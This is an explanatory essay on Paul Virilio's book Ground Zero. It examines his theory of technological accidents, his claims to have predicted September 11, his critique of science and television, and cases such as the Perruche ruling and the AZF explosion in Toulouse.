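# Paul Virilio's Ground Zero (2002): September 11, Accident and Progress

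## What is Ground Zero, and which of Virilio's earlier ideas does it rest on?

*Ground Zero* is a short book by Paul Virilio (1932–2018), a French urbanist and theorist of technology. It is dated October 2001, the month after the September 11 attacks, and Verso published it in English in 2002. Virilio treats the attacks as a symptom of technical progress that has escaped control. The book rests on a theory of accidents that he had been developing since at least the early 1990s, and on a 1993 essay about an earlier attempt to destroy the World Trade Center.

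Virilio spent the Second World War as a boy in Nantes, where Allied bombers wrecked the city while German troops held it. The sea was an hour away, but he had never seen it because the coast was a forbidden zone. At the liberation he rushed to the beaches and found them littered with the bunkers of the Atlantic Wall, the German line of coastal defences. He photographed them from 1957 to 1965. He told John Armitage (1999), in *From Modernism to Hypermodernism and Beyond*, that the bunkers made him understand how total the war had been, since it had reorganised the land as well as killing people. They also turned him towards architecture and town planning, which he later taught in Paris. At eighteen he had converted to Christianity in the company of worker-priests, and he called himself an "anarcho-Christian". This background bears on *Ground Zero*. Virilio habitually looked at a technology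 through the destruction it makes possible, and he rejected any scientific programme for improving human beings.

### One book, two titles

The Paris publisher Galilée issued the French text in 2002 as *Ce qui arrive* ("what happens"). Its full title is *Ce qui arrive. Naissance de la philofolie*, as given in Galilée's own list of Virilio's works in *Le Futurisme de l'instant* (2009) and in the list in *L'administration de la peur* (2010). The subtitle means "birth of philofolly", Virilio's coinage for a love of madness that he sees driving modern science. A French library record lists the book at 108 pages and omits the subtitle.

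Chris Turner translated the book into English. Verso published the translation for the first anniversary of the attacks, in a series that, according to Penguin Random House, also included books by the philosophers Jean Baudrillard and Slavoj Žižek. The title *Ground Zero* suited the series but is slightly misleading for this book, since it leads readers to expect a study of September 11. The French title and subtitle refer to accidents and to science gone mad, which is closer to the contents. Even the publisher's blurb mentions September 11 only after progress, advertising and television ratings. Anne-Marie Obajtek-Kirkwood (2005), reviewing the translation, listed its themes: science as "the only religion of the future", history as "bunk", the danger in every information system, the impatience of the powerful with human limits, art's relation to science and money, states and terrorism, and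 the waning of democracy. She also complained that Virilio digresses so much that he loses track of the themes he announces.

*Ground Zero*'s French title, *Ce qui arrive*, is also the name Virilio gave to an exhibition about accidents that opened in Paris in November 2002. The exhibition's catalogue, called *Unknown Quantity* in English, is a separate work, so a reference that gives only "Virilio, *Ce qui arrive*" can mean either book.

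### From the shipwreck to the integral accident

"What happens" is also nearly a definition of "accident" in an older, philosophical sense. Philosophers since Aristotle have distinguished a thing's substance, what it necessarily is, from its accidents, which happen to it without belonging to its essence. A ship has to be a vessel that travels on water, but it is accidental that it is black or lying in Le Havre this week. Virilio applies this distinction to machines. The substance is the invented object, and the accident is whatever unexpectedly happens to it. He uses the word in both its everyday and philosophical senses at once. A shipwreck, for example, is both a disaster and something a ship doesn't have to undergo in order to be a ship.

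The rest of the argument depends on Virilio's claim that whoever invents the ship invents the shipwreck. He told Armitage that the wreck is "exactly contemporaneous" with the ship, and in the same way the railway brought the railway disaster and the aeroplane brought the air crash. In a passage that Featherstone quotes, he adds electricity and electrocution, and calls the accident "an inverted miracle, a secular miracle, a revelation". By January 2002, in the essay *Un crime d'architecte*, he had added the computer and its bug, and the tower and its collapse. Each of these is a specific accident, a failure created along with one particular invention.

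Taken literally, this is odd, since nobody had to wreck a ship to invent one. Inventing the ship did make shipwrecks possible, and unavoidably so, because anything that floats can sink. Whether a particular ship is wrecked remains a matter of chance. Virilio tends to blur the possibility of an accident with its occurrence, but the possibility is enough to support his practical complaint that people look at the vehicle and ignore the accident, and that publicity for new inventions encourages them to do so.

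Virilio (2001) made the point more carefully in *Da política do pior ao melhor das utopias*, a March 2001 interview with the Brazilian journal *Revista FAMECOS*, where he played on the words *monstration* and *demonstration*. Advertisers and promoters show a technology off (*monstration*), while its failure proves where its limits lie (*demonstration*). On this view, people learned something about ships from the *Titanic* that they had not learned from Archimedes' account of bodies in water. Virilio meant this as a method for studying technology. He resented the charge that he was against machines (he was fond of motorcycles, and told Armitage he was an Apple fan) and preferred to call himself an art critic of technology.

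So far, every accident has happened in a particular place, as when the *Titanic* sank at a latitude and longitude that anyone can look up. To explain why this should change, Virilio draws on dromology, his name for the study of speed as a political and social force, from the Greek *dromos*, a race, which he had set out in *Vitesse et politique* in 1977. He wanted a study of the distribution of speed to match economists' study of the distribution of wealth, because he thought the two were linked. The people at the top of a society had cavalry, fleets and fast messengers, and the slow were at the bottom. For most of history the race was about transport, and each gain was relative, as when trains outpaced horses and jets outpaced trains. In his account, electronic signals differ because they travel at the speed of light, and nothing will ever overtake them. Once people depend on a network that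 works at that speed, a failure in it can spread beyond one place.

This is the integral accident, which sets off other accidents in a chain and reaches everyone at once through the network. In the Brazilian interview, Virilio asked his questioner to imagine four billion people online within about twenty years. The smallest mishap on the internet would then, he said, concern the whole world in the same instant. He said the integral accident existed "in potential", not that it had already happened, and he declined to describe it in advance. Computer viruses and the fall of internet shares on the Nasdaq were early signs.

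The distinction between local and integral accidents is less firm than it sounds. In 1999 Virilio gave the Chernobyl reactor disaster as a small example of an event in one place that might spread to everything. In March 2001 he classed it as local, because the reactor exploded at a known spot and contaminated Kiev and a part of Europe. The semiotician Paolo Fabbri, in the obituary *Paul Virilio, 1932–2018*, classes it as integral, along with the destruction of the Twin Towers. Virilio also insisted that the millennium bug, the date fault that programmers expected to disrupt computers on 1 January 2000, had taken place "in another form", because companies had spent around 400 billion dollars preventing it. If a prevented accident counts as one that occurred, it is hard to see what could count against the theory.

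### The crash of 1987 as a worked example

The stock-market crash of October 1987 probably best shows all the steps together. The substance is the stock exchange, where people buy and sell at prices that everyone can see. Virilio says that the economy consists of information, so for him the exchange is above all an information system. Its specific accident is the crash, in which prices fall and more people sell because they see them falling. He cites the crash of 1929 as an example.

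Once exchanges quoted prices automatically, and Wall Street and the City of London were linked to each other and to other markets, a break could occur in all of them at once. In Virilio's view, this happened in 1987. The chain reaction comes from programmed trading, in which computers place orders by rule when prices move. A fall triggers sales, which deepen the fall and trigger more sales, with no pause for a person to think. Virilio told Armitage that "a very small occurrence changes everything".

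Virilio was more cautious about the example of the 1987 crash than his readers sometimes are. In *The Silence of the Lambs* (1996), his published conversation with Oliveira, the crash is only "a possible symptom" of a global accident. He called the Asian financial crisis of the late 1990s an integral accident, then corrected himself with "well, almost". In 2001 he said that a crash would *necessarily* be worldwide only once all the world's banks and exchanges were interconnected, so 1987 is a partial model.

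Virilio himself raises a further difficulty. In *Un crime d'architecte* he remarks that the Wall Street crash of 24 October 1929 came shortly before the collapse of the old world's political balance. That financial accident had global consequences decades before electronic trading, so the computers of 1987 more obviously added speed than reach. As a dromologist, Virilio believes that enough speed turns one kind of accident into another, but the 1987 example doesn't prove it.

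### The 1993 essay: did Virilio predict September 11?

Unlike the crash of 1987, the van bombing of the World Trade Center in February 1993 was planned. Virilio wrote about it within weeks in "New York délire", an essay published in the French weekly *Globe*. He reprinted the essay in *Un paysage d'événements* (1996), which Julie Rose translated into English as *A Landscape of Events* (2000).

Sources disagree about the date. Virilio gives 30 March 1993 in a note to *Un crime d'architecte*. The Spanish extract, Virilio's *Nueva York delira* (2002), ends with 30 March 1995, but the year is an obvious misprint. He said 20 March when he answered further questions from *Revista FAMECOS* by e-mail after September 11. The date of 30 March 1993 looks right, because Virilio discusses a bombing in Calcutta that he places on 17 March, and three days would have been little time for a weekly.

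Virilio opened the essay by claiming that this was the first attack of the post-Cold War period and the start of a new kind of terrorism, which had nothing in common with the recurrent bombings in Ireland and England. The attack differed in its aim. The bombers had put several hundred kilos of explosive at the foundations of a 400-metre tower, and Virilio argued that they meant to bring it down and kill tens of thousands of people, causing as much destruction with one bomb as a massive air raid. He compared the van to the bombs of Hiroshima and Nagasaki because he thought it marked a new era in war, in which the balance of terror between nuclear powers was giving way to an imbalance.

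Virilio expected more such attacks for two reasons. The first was that explosive charges were getting smaller and more powerful, so a handful of people, eventually a single person, could do the damage that once took a fleet. He put this in capitals as an equation in which one man equals one total war. The second was television. He wrote that terrorist attacks have no political meaning without the coverage they are bound to receive, and that a small group with that coverage could put pressure on opinion across the world. Raising such a group took only modest funds and enough charisma, "religious or otherwise". Virilio then grouped the New York attack with the bombings of the same weeks at the Bombay stock exchange and in Calcutta's business district, and with a recent IRA attack on the City of London. The causes had no apparent connection, but all the targets were centres of trade or telecommunications,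 so he concluded that the attackers wanted to devastate the main centres of the world market.

Much of this holds up. In 2001 a small, cheaply equipped, religiously inspired group did destroy the World Trade Center in front of the world's cameras. But part of what looks like prophecy is a description of the 1993 bombing. The bombers already had the idea of felling a tower from below, and Virilio inferred their intention from where they had parked. He did predict that others would go on attacking the great market cities with the same ambition.

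In the Spanish extract, Virilio does not anticipate the weapon used on September 11. He mentions aircraft only as a comparison, suggesting that a lone bomber might soon match the destructive power of a fleet or squadron. He was extrapolating from better explosives, but the hijackers brought none and used the speed and fuel of airliners instead.

After the attacks, Virilio claimed to have predicted more than the extract shows. He told *Revista FAMECOS* that in 1993 he had warned of a total attack to bring down "the two towers", that people had called him apocalyptic for it, and that the essay foresaw the type of attack carried out on September 11. The extract describes one tower and a bomb. In the same answers he explained the disaster by the speed of the object that struck the buildings and by the conversion of a means of transport into a weapon, but neither idea is in the extract. His claim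 is also hard to reconcile with *Un crime d'architecte*, written a few months later, which identifies the tower's specific accident as its "unforeseeable" collapse.

Admirers say without qualification that Virilio predicted September 11. The critic David Levi Strauss, whom Radio Ecoshock quotes, lists the attacks among Virilio's predictions and ranks him near the top of all theorists for prescience. But before the attacks, when Srdjan Smajic reviewed *A Landscape of Events* in 2001, he did not mention its World Trade Center essay and wrote that Virilio had already said everything in the book many times.

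## What does the book say about progress and the mass media?

*Ground Zero* is only occasionally about September 11. Its argument starts in the Renaissance and ends with television, and Spencer (2003) sets out most of the steps in *Attacked from Within*, a review of all three Verso books. The cultural critic Mark Fisher, who blogged as k-punk, had trouble finding any subject in the book besides September 11. In *Does anyone understand Paul Virilio?* (2004), he describes it as a "generalized complaint" and asks what the complaint is against.

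### Progress as a love of madness

Virilio thinks that almost everything in Western history since the Renaissance has been a disaster. He says Protestantism and the scientific revolution brought about an "egocentric revolution" (p. 7), which Spencer describes as based on a gnostic hatred of matter. The Gnostics were religious groups of late antiquity, many of whom believed that a lesser god had made the material world and that the spirit had to escape from it. Virilio sees the same wish in modern science. He says researchers treat the body's limits, above all birth from two parents and death, as faults to be corrected.

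Virilio also argues that science has taken the place of religion. Obajtek-Kirkwood points to page 16, where Virilio quotes the psychoanalyst Élisabeth Roudinesco on the loss of faith in God, in analysis or in anything else, and to page 12, where he calls the faith that remains "scientific integrism". The insult is clearer in French, where *intégrisme* means religious fundamentalism and first referred to Catholics who refused any compromise with the modern world. Virilio was accusing scientists of a vice that French secularists usually attribute to the Church. Obajtek-Kirkwood compares his worry to that of Hannah Arendt, who wrote half a century earlier that science had become an idol, expected to cure the evils of existence and transform human nature.

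Virilio thinks the motive behind research is philofolly, a word that parodies "philosophy", the love of wisdom. On page 14 the English text has "philanoia". He defined it more fully in the essay for his exhibition, a companion text quoted in Datacide's *Say Fear Is a Man's Best Friend*, as a "love of the radically unthought", in which people stop being troubled by the senselessness of what they do and begin to delight in it. The idea is more plausible than the word suggests, because Virilio only needs to show that people can enjoy not knowing where an invention will lead, not that scientists are mad.

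Virilio believes that law, religion and disgust no longer hold such enthusiasm back. On page 2 he writes of a "prohibition to prohibit", echoing the May 1968 slogan that it is forbidden to forbid. Spencer takes the phrase to cover both the worship of technology and the liberal idea of freedom, which together leave nobody willing to say no. Virilio's main example is the human embryo, which he says has become a processed good. Obajtek-Kirkwood, who reviewed the book together with *Crepuscular Dawn*, Virilio's interviews with Sylvère Lotringer, reports that Virilio likens genetic engineering to nineteenth-century eugenics and to Josef Mengele's experiments in the concentration camps.

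The book's history is shaky. Copernicus, Galileo and Descartes were all Catholics, and people who spend their lives measuring matter don't usually hate it. But a reader can still accept that some researchers would like to abolish death without tracing that wish back to Luther.

### The court case about "the harm of being born"

One of Virilio's examples tests the "prohibition to prohibit". According to k-punk, Virilio was dismayed that French judges had compensated a disabled teenager "for the harm of being born" although they had also denied that an unborn child is a person. k-punk doesn't name the case, but the details fit that of Nicolas Perruche, who was seventeen when the Cour de cassation, France's highest court for civil and criminal cases, ruled in his favour on 17 November 2000. The ruling caused an outcry and came eleven months before the date on the book.

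During her pregnancy, Perruche's mother was tested for antibodies to rubella, a disease that can seriously harm a foetus. She had decided to have an abortion if she was infected. Mistakes by the doctor and the laboratory led her to believe she was immune, and her son was born with severe disabilities. In 1993 the Paris appeal court held that the parents should be compensated for their own loss, and nobody disputed that afterwards. The remaining dispute was over the son's separate claim, which the appeal court in Orléans rejected in February 1999. The judges reasoned that rubella alone had caused his disabilities and no treatment could have lessened them, so the mistakes had caused only his birth. They held that nobody has a right to be born or not to be born.

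The Cour de cassation overturned this decision. The mistakes had prevented the mother from choosing an abortion to avoid the birth of a disabled child. The judges held that the child could therefore claim compensation for the harm resulting from his disability.

Virilio's version, as k-punk gives it, is inaccurate on two points. The judges sent the case back to the Paris appeal court without awarding damages, and they considered the harm to be the disability rather than the birth. "The harm of being born" was the opponents' phrase, and it appears in the title of a bill that senators introduced to forbid such claims.

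The opponents had a serious reason for using it. *Rapport d'information sur la jurisprudence « Perruche »* (Garrec, 2002) contains the French Senate law committee's hearings from December 2001. The law professor Catherine Labrusse-Riou told the committee that she had never understood how anyone could reasonably separate the disability from the life in such cases, because the only way to prevent the disability was to end the life. If she was right, Virilio correctly described what the judges' decision amounted to, even though he misreported what they said.

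The other ruling he had in mind is probably one from 29 June 2001. According to a later bill in the Assemblée nationale, a drunk driver had injured a woman who was six months pregnant. The Cour de cassation held that the driver had not committed involuntary homicide against the unborn child, because judges must interpret criminal law strictly and other statutes deal with the embryo and the foetus. This decision concerned the scope of one criminal offence, so it doesn't contradict the Perruche ruling, in which a living person was making a civil claim.

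The Perruche case soon looked like weak evidence that nobody dares to prohibit anything. France's national ethics committee had already warned in May 2001 that recognising a right not to be born risked putting eugenic pressure on parents and doctors. The first article of a law of 4 March 2002, quoted in the Conseil constitutionnel's *Commentaire de la décision n° 2010-2 QPC* (2010), bars anyone from claiming harm from the mere fact of being born. Le Quotidien du Médecin's *La loi anti-Perruche reste d'actualité* explains that parents can still claim for their own loss if a clear medical error left the disability undetected. Virilio couldn't have known about the law in October 2001, but it was six months old when the English edition appeared.

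The case doesn't show much philofolly either. Everyone who spoke at the Senate hearings agreed that France did too little for disabled people, and that parents went to court to secure a decent life for their children. More narrowly, the case shows that once there was a test for rubella, the birth of a child with its effects could be somebody's mistake rather than a misfortune. Virilio could have made better use of the example by calling the false result the specific accident of prenatal testing.

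### Ratings in place of votes

Spencer links Virilio's two subjects, progress and the media, through the desire for immortality. People who want to escape the body's limits also want to escape being in one place at one time, and live communication seems to let them. Virilio writes that technologies working at the speed of light have created a "uchronia", the temporal equivalent of a utopia: a time that doesn't exist (page 15). Geopolitics gives way to "chronopolitics", in which speed counts for more than territory (page 31). He complains that the new means of communication do away with "the near" (page 41).

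The political harm comes from everyone seeing the same thing at the same moment. Viewers have no time to think it over or hear a different account from a neighbour, so they react together and their opinions become synchronized. The people who supply the pictures then have more power than those who win the argument. Virilio says on pages 30–31 that this telecracy, the rule of television and its ratings, is triumphing over universal suffrage.

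Virilio (1998) had explained the psychology better in *The Media Coup d'Etat*, an essay dated May 1994. He observes that there are as many Madame Bovarys as there are readers of Flaubert's novel, because each reader has to imagine her. A cinema audience receives its images ready-made but can still remember them. Television news, he claims, leaves no active memory, only an emotional reaction. That last claim is surely too strong, since years later many people could still describe the pictures of September 11.

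Virilio spoke more about emotion after the attacks. In *Conflicts*, the transcript of a 2002 videoconference, he told the media theorist Derrick de Kerckhove that the Industrial Revolution standardized products and opinions, whereas the information revolution synchronizes opinions, so that people hold them at the same instant. He called the perfect synchronization of the world's opinions and emotions an "absolute accident", an idea close to the integral accident of his earlier work. He also considered this synchronization a tyranny that even Orwell had not foreseen.

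The book's main example is Silvio Berlusconi, the Italian television magnate who won the general election of May 2001. In a passage quoted in a tribute by Naief Yehya, which Radio Ecoshock reproduces, Virilio writes that Italy "has just toppled over" into a system where people no longer choose between left and right but between politics and the media. He calls this a "ludic democracy for infantilized tele-citizens", a democracy played as a game.

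Virilio had already announced in the 1994 essay, written after Berlusconi's first victory, that Italians now had to choose between politics and the media. But in 1996, between Berlusconi's two victories, they voted his opponents into office although he still owned his channels. This counts against the idea that ratings have replaced votes. Television no doubt helped him win, but the 1994 essay also gives other explanations for his rise. Corruption trials had discredited the old parties, and young Italians, more than half of whom voted for his coalition, were facing unemployment.

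Virilio extends the argument from elections to war. On page 42 he calls reality television an "image strategy" and the "direct successor" of the Gulf and Kosovo wars. Obajtek-Kirkwood explains that armies have always wanted the commanding view, which they once had from watchtowers and now have from satellites, with the television screen as a relay. In Kosovo in 1999 the Western side fought entirely from the air, the two declared enemies never met, and control of the picture became the goal. Reality television presumably continues this by turning constant surveillance on volunteers, for an audience that is also far away and safe. The comparison works, but the claim of direct descent is doubtful, because American public television had already made a series out of one family's daily life in 1973.

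The live coverage of September 11 gives Virilio a better example. He writes that many viewers thought they were watching one of the many disaster films on television, and realized the attacks were real only when they switched channels and found the same pictures on every station. Checking one source against others was sensible, and it led these viewers to the right answer. But the check was weaker than it felt, because stations that share the same pictures can also share the same error. The example makes Virilio's worry about synchronization easy to understand without a theory of the Renaissance.

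Virilio was one of many people who compared the September 11 attacks to cinema. Smelik (2017), in *Mediating Memories*, calls the comparison with a Hollywood film a cliché by now and lists *The Towering Inferno* among the films people mentioned. Yet in his earlier essay on the 1993 van bombing, Virilio had complained that the media kept calling the bombing a remake of *The Towering Inferno* when it was a strategic event.

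Virilio also quotes the composer Karlheinz Stockhausen, who was reported as calling the attacks "the greatest work of art there has ever been". Virilio thought that artists had taken over the methods of advertising, and on page 52 he lists body art among the signs of a hatred of the living organism. Stockhausen's remark supported this argument because he seemed to judge a massacre by its effect on the audience. Yet the organisers of his concerts in Hamburg cancelled them over the remark, so plenty of people still distinguished between an atrocity and a work of art.

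### Many examples, one cause

Besides embryos, Italian elections and reality television, Spencer mentions raves and "museomania", the craze for museums, as symptoms. Spencer also finds a hint that mad cow disease, foot-and-mouth disease and the anthrax outbreaks belong to the same history of technology. Virilio attributes nearly all of these symptoms to a single drive at work for five centuries.

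All these things can be described in the same words without having the same cause. People at a rave enjoy their bodies for hours, and people in a museum look after material objects. If both can express a hatred of matter, almost anything can. People can also act on more specific explanations, which they can't do with one that goes back to the Renaissance. Better support for disabled people would have removed much of the reason for suing in the Perruche case, and limits on media ownership would have dealt with Berlusconi's channels.

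Datacide raises a related objection to the exhibition, where Virilio grouped earthquakes, reactor explosions and September 11 together as accidents. The reviewer argues that these events share suddenness, but that looking only at this cuts each one off from the slow history that produced it. Virilio could reply that he was working as a critic, not a historian, and that a critic may point out similarities. That would be a fair defence of the examples as illustrations of an attitude, but it wouldn't make them evidence of what caused that attitude.

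### Is it a Catholic book?

Fisher could follow one line of argument. He read *Ground Zero* as a "Procreationist assault" on a culture that Virilio believes has turned against birth, and he thought Virilio's Catholicism was strongly evident. Spencer similarly found "Catholic connotations" in how Virilio writes about life, and he took the attack on reproductive technology to be a defence of biological parenthood.

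Considerable evidence supports this. Virilio had converted at eighteen. He counts Protestantism among the causes of the West's decline since the Renaissance, and he finds in modern science an error that the early Church condemned as heresy. His examples repeatedly involve embryos, parents and birth. Obajtek-Kirkwood reports that he heard in genetic research the promise "Thou shalt NOT surely die", the serpent's words to Eve in Genesis. Virilio (1998) had already cited Pope John Paul II's denunciation of the militarization of science and its "culture of death" in *La bombe informatique*.

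This reading even partly explains the pages on television. If what matters most is that people are born into bodies and live beside one another, then replacing neighbors with faces on a screen does damage similar to replacing parents with a laboratory. But Virilio could argue against telecracy without any of this, and in the 1994 essay he largely did.

Virilio's Catholic faith probably explains why he chose these examples, but it doesn't determine whether he was right about them. One reader who commented on Fisher's post wrote that Virilio makes much more sense once you find out about the Catholicism, "but you lose all sympathy". That seems hasty, since Labrusse-Riou objected to the Perruche ruling as firmly as Virilio did but told the senators that she was not hostile to the abortion law, and the ethics committee based its warning about eugenics on law and medicine.

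## In what sense was September 11 an accident?

In *Ground Zero*, Virilio describes the September 11 attacks as war and as crime. He states outright only in the companion texts that accident and attack are becoming hard to tell apart, though readers often associate that idea with *Ground Zero*. It does not appear in any of the book's passages on the attacks that reviewers and commentators quote. The closest remarks they quote, both in Obajtek-Kirkwood, are about war in general. Virilio writes that nuclear deterrence ended the distinction between wartime and peacetime (p. 52) and that professional soldiers now die in ways more typical of epidemics or industrial accidents (p. 43).

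### The attackers in the book

On page 82 Virilio calls the attacks acts of "total war", carried out with a bare minimum of means. Historians normally use the term for a war in which a state mobilises its whole economy and treats the enemy's civilians as targets. Virilio applies it to attacks on civilians without that mobilisation, as he had in his 1993 essay. He writes that "the Manhattan skyline became the front of the new war" and that the damage to the Pentagon hardly counted, because the World Trade Center was what exploded in people's minds. He also expected lasting harm to American capitalism, which looks exaggerated given that the New York Stock Exchange reopened six days after the attacks.

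Virilio emphasizes that nobody had openly claimed the attacks when he finished the book. He writes that the attackers' anonymity signals the rise of a "global covert state", which he also calls "the unknown quantity of a private criminality". He seems to mean that a hidden private group had acquired a power to make war that used to belong to states, and was accountable to nobody. He connects this to his complaint about science by adding that the "high priests" of progress had dreamed for centuries of such a power beyond good and evil.

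The anonymity didn't last. The FBI named the nineteen hijackers within three days, and Osama bin Laden acknowledged his role in a video in 2004. Al-Qaeda also depended on an ordinary state, since the Taliban government sheltered it in Afghanistan. In his late-2001 answers to *Revista FAMECOS*, Virilio said that bin Laden might be a cover for something more complex. His caution was reasonable at the time, but it is weak evidence for a new kind of state.

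Virilio places the attackers in two groups. One is a "global sub-proletariat" of displaced migrants, whom he thinks Muslim fundamentalists manipulate. According to Spencer, Virilio thinks these people receive both bombs and humanitarian aid from the West, and that both come from the same bankrupt politics. The other group is an elite of rich students and technicians who resemble the "suicidal" members of Heaven's Gate. That comparison appears in the book's opening matter and in Penguin Random House's description of the book, so the wording may be the publisher's. The idea is probably Virilio's own, because Spencer reports that he considered the wealthy elite of Arab society as much in love with technological nihilism as the United States was.

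Heaven's Gate was a Californian sect that earned money by designing websites. In March 1997, 39 of its members killed themselves, believing that they would leave their bodies for a spacecraft travelling behind a comet. The case probably appealed to Virilio because he thought modern technology rested on a hatred of the body. But unlike the hijackers, the sect's members killed only themselves. The description of the hijackers is also only partly accurate. It fits the pilots who had studied in Hamburg, but the 9/11 Commission, the official American inquiry, found that most of the Saudis recruited to overpower the crews were unemployed and had no more than a secondary education. They weren't displaced migrants either.

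Spencer welcomed these pages because they bring class into the discussion. Yet when an interviewer for *Revista FAMECOS* asked whether September 11 belonged to a new phase of the struggle between rich and poor, Virilio called the suggestion nonsense and said that Marxism couldn't explain the attacks. His answer is consistent with the book if he thought that the leaders used poor people's grievances without sharing them.

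### How September 11 became an accident

In that same exchange, the interviewer, Juremir Machado da Silva, asked whether the attacks could count as the first total accident of the age of globalisation. Virilio said yes and called them a foretaste of what might happen next. The phrase was da Silva's, but it fitted the integral accident that Virilio had described to da Silva in March.

A few lines later Virilio called the destruction of the World Trade Center the third crime against humanity, after Auschwitz and Hiroshima. Such a crime is deliberate, so he clearly wasn't denying that the hijackers meant to do it. He also said that the world had moved from "substantial" war, meaning conventional war, to "accidental" war, which he described as a civil war marked by a conflict between man and machine. He was playing on the philosophical distinction between substance and accident. Armies have always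 been part of war, but an airliner becomes a weapon only because somebody uses it as one.

Virilio addressed this question most clearly a year later, in the foreword to his exhibition *Unknown Quantity*. He writes that using airliners to destroy buildings, and being prepared to die doing it, creates "a fatal confusion between the attack and the accident". He quotes the poet Paul Valéry's definition of an accident as the appearance of a quality of a thing that another of its qualities had masked.

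Valéry's definition of an accident does not require chance. An airliner that has just taken off for a long flight carries many tonnes of fuel at hundreds of kilometres an hour, though passengers think of it as transport. The hijackers exposed a danger that the airliner's usefulness had hidden. In this sense September 11 was both an accident of the aeroplane and an attack by the hijackers, so Virilio can speak of a "deliberate accident" without contradicting himself. However, he and his readers use the phrase for several different claims, which makes it less clear what he can conclude from it.

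### A weakness for someone to use

The most modest claim is that an attacker can exploit a failure built into a technology, here the tower's liability to collapse. In *Un crime d'architecte* Virilio blames the builders for continuing to put up towers after decades in which aircraft had flattened cities. He remarks that generals are said to be always one war behind, and asks how many wars behind the builders are. He had told *Revista FAMECOS* that no steel, concrete or glass could withstand the impact of an object at such speed. He said that nobody can build a tower that works as a bunker, so buildings meant to shelter people become traps.

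Both towers survived the impact. The south tower stood for 56 minutes afterwards and the north tower for 102, which gave thousands of people time to get out. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology concluded in 2005 that the crashes had knocked the fireproofing off the steel and that the fires had then weakened it. Its engineers thought the towers would probably have stayed up if the fireproofing had stayed on. Virilio was right that the attackers exploited a weakness in the towers, but that weakness was narrower than he thought, and engineers could reduce it.

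The hijackers' intentions matter even in Virilio's account. He argues that they wanted less to kill New Yorkers than to attack an "architectural vision". He points out that Mohamed Atta, who flew the first plane, had trained as an architect in Cairo, continued his studies in Hamburg and complained about the towers going up in Middle Eastern cities. Virilio compares him to Albert Speer, Hitler's architect, who designed buildings with their future ruins in mind and later organised a suicidal total war. He also calls the attack the destruction of a rival Mecca.

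Virilio's portrait of Atta is striking, but Atta didn't choose the target. According to the 9/11 Commission, bin Laden and his associates had the World Trade Center on their list by the spring of 1999, and Atta reached Afghanistan late that year. More importantly, Virilio is looking for a motive in Atta's student years, and we don't explain accidents by someone's motive for causing them. The weakness of the towers explains how the attack could kill so many people, but explaining why it happened at all requires the planners' aims.

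### Toulouse and the anthrax letters

A second claim is that people often can't tell at first whether they are seeing an accident or an attack. When a plane hit the north tower at 8.46 on September 11, many people assumed that the pilot had made a terrible mistake. Occupants of the south tower heard an announcement that their building was safe and that they could stay in their offices or return to them. A second plane hit the south tower at 9.03, and the seventeen minutes of confusion probably increased the number of deaths.

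The confusion between accident and attack lasted much longer in Toulouse. On 21 September 2001, ten days after the attacks, a store of ammonium nitrate exploded at the city's AZF fertiliser plant. The explosion killed 31 people, left a crater 65 metres long and damaged more than 25,000 homes. Many residents first thought of terrorism. In his foreword, Virilio lists the explosion with the *Titanic* and Chernobyl among the accidents that industry had mass-produced. He doesn't mention there that anyone suspected an attack, and he doesn't use the case to test his claim about confusion, although it is a better test than September 11.

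According to the French Ministry of Sustainable Development's *Explosion in the AZF fertilizer plant* (2013), no tangible facts support the theory of an attack. In their final 2006 report, the court's experts blamed a chemical accident. They believed that someone had tipped about 500 kilos of ammonium nitrate, mixed with a few dozen kilos of a chlorine compound for treating swimming pools, onto the main pile about twenty minutes before the explosion. The ministry noted that the parties had still not agreed on a cause.

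The courts took eighteen years to settle the case. In 2009 the first court acquitted the plant's manager and its owner, Grande Paroisse, giving them the benefit of the doubt. Hecquet (2012), a chemist who testified at the appeal and had once worked for the owner, reports that the first judge thought a chemical cause very probable but couldn't completely exclude a deliberate act. The appeal court convicted both defendants in 2012. Bloomberg Law's *French Court Erases Convictions of Total Subsidiary in 2001 Chemical Disaster* (2015) reports that France's highest court threw out those convictions in January 2015. A court in Paris convicted them again in 2017, and the highest court upheld that judgment in 2019.

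Everyone involved treated the question of whether this was an accident as one with an answer, even though the country couldn't settle it for years. The police looked for evidence of a bomb, the chemists tested mixtures, and the company's lawyers fought over the results because the answer would decide who had to pay. The long uncertainty looks like what Virilio described, but the investigators and lawyers would have had no reason to do this work if the distinction between accident and attack had been dissolving.

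The convictions were for involuntary homicide through negligence. Virilio's pair of terms leaves out this case, in which someone is to blame for a disaster they did not want. The ministry explains that the plant's safety studies covered dozens of scenarios but excluded the detonation of ammonium nitrate, because past experience made it seem unlikely. Yet on 21 September 1921, eighty years earlier to the day, a pile containing the same substance had exploded at Oppau in Germany and killed 561 people. This supports Virilio's older complaint that people admire an invention and forget its accident. It also shows why people should still ask who was responsible after calling a disaster an accident.

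Officials made the opposite mistake with the anthrax letters, at first treating an attack as a natural infection. In the autumn of 2001 someone posted anthrax spores to American news organisations and two senators, killing five people and making seventeen others ill. When doctors diagnosed the first case in early October, the US health secretary called it isolated and mentioned that the patient had drunk from a stream. Virilio finished *Ground Zero* that month, and in it he hints that anthrax belonged to the same technological history as BSE (mad cow disease) and foot-and-mouth disease.

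BSE, foot-and-mouth and the anthrax letters have less in common than their appearance in the news suggests, since only the letters were an attack. BSE spread because farmers fed cattle the ground-up remains of other cattle, as a British public inquiry had reported in 2000. Foot-and-mouth is an old animal disease, and the British outbreak of 2001 probably began with pigs that ate infected waste food. In 2010 the US Justice Department concluded that Bruce Ivins, a microbiologist at an army laboratory that worked on defences against anthrax, had acted alone in sending the letters. Ivins had killed himself in 2008, before any trial, and in 2011 a National Research Council committee found that the scientific evidence alone was not enough to establish where the spores came from.

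If the Justice Department was right, Virilio's hint was better than he could have known. A laboratory that existed to protect people from a weapon had supplied it, which is close to what he meant by a specific accident. But Ivins would still have had to fill the envelopes. The laboratory's managers would be answerable for poor security and Ivins for murder, and describing both as one technological history obscures that difference.

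### Live pictures and a second Sarajevo

Virilio's third claim is that live broadcasting turns a local event into a global one. In the 2002 videoconference archived by Ars Electronica, he said that people now live in global time rather than local time, and that losing distance is in a way losing politics. On September 11, for example, cameras were already pointing at the north tower when the second plane arrived, so people far from New York watched the crash live.

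In an integral accident the damage would have to reach everyone, but on September 11 only the pictures did. Viewers in Paris were shocked and frightened, but the buildings around them were unharmed. The disruptions that did spread came mostly from decisions, as when American officials grounded all civil flights. Virilio complains in *Un crime d'architecte* that broadcasters repeated the towers' fall in a loop, and that the effect on viewers was like a hypnotist snapping his fingers. The repetition was also a decision, which editors could have reversed, so calling its effect an accident weakens the criticism of them.

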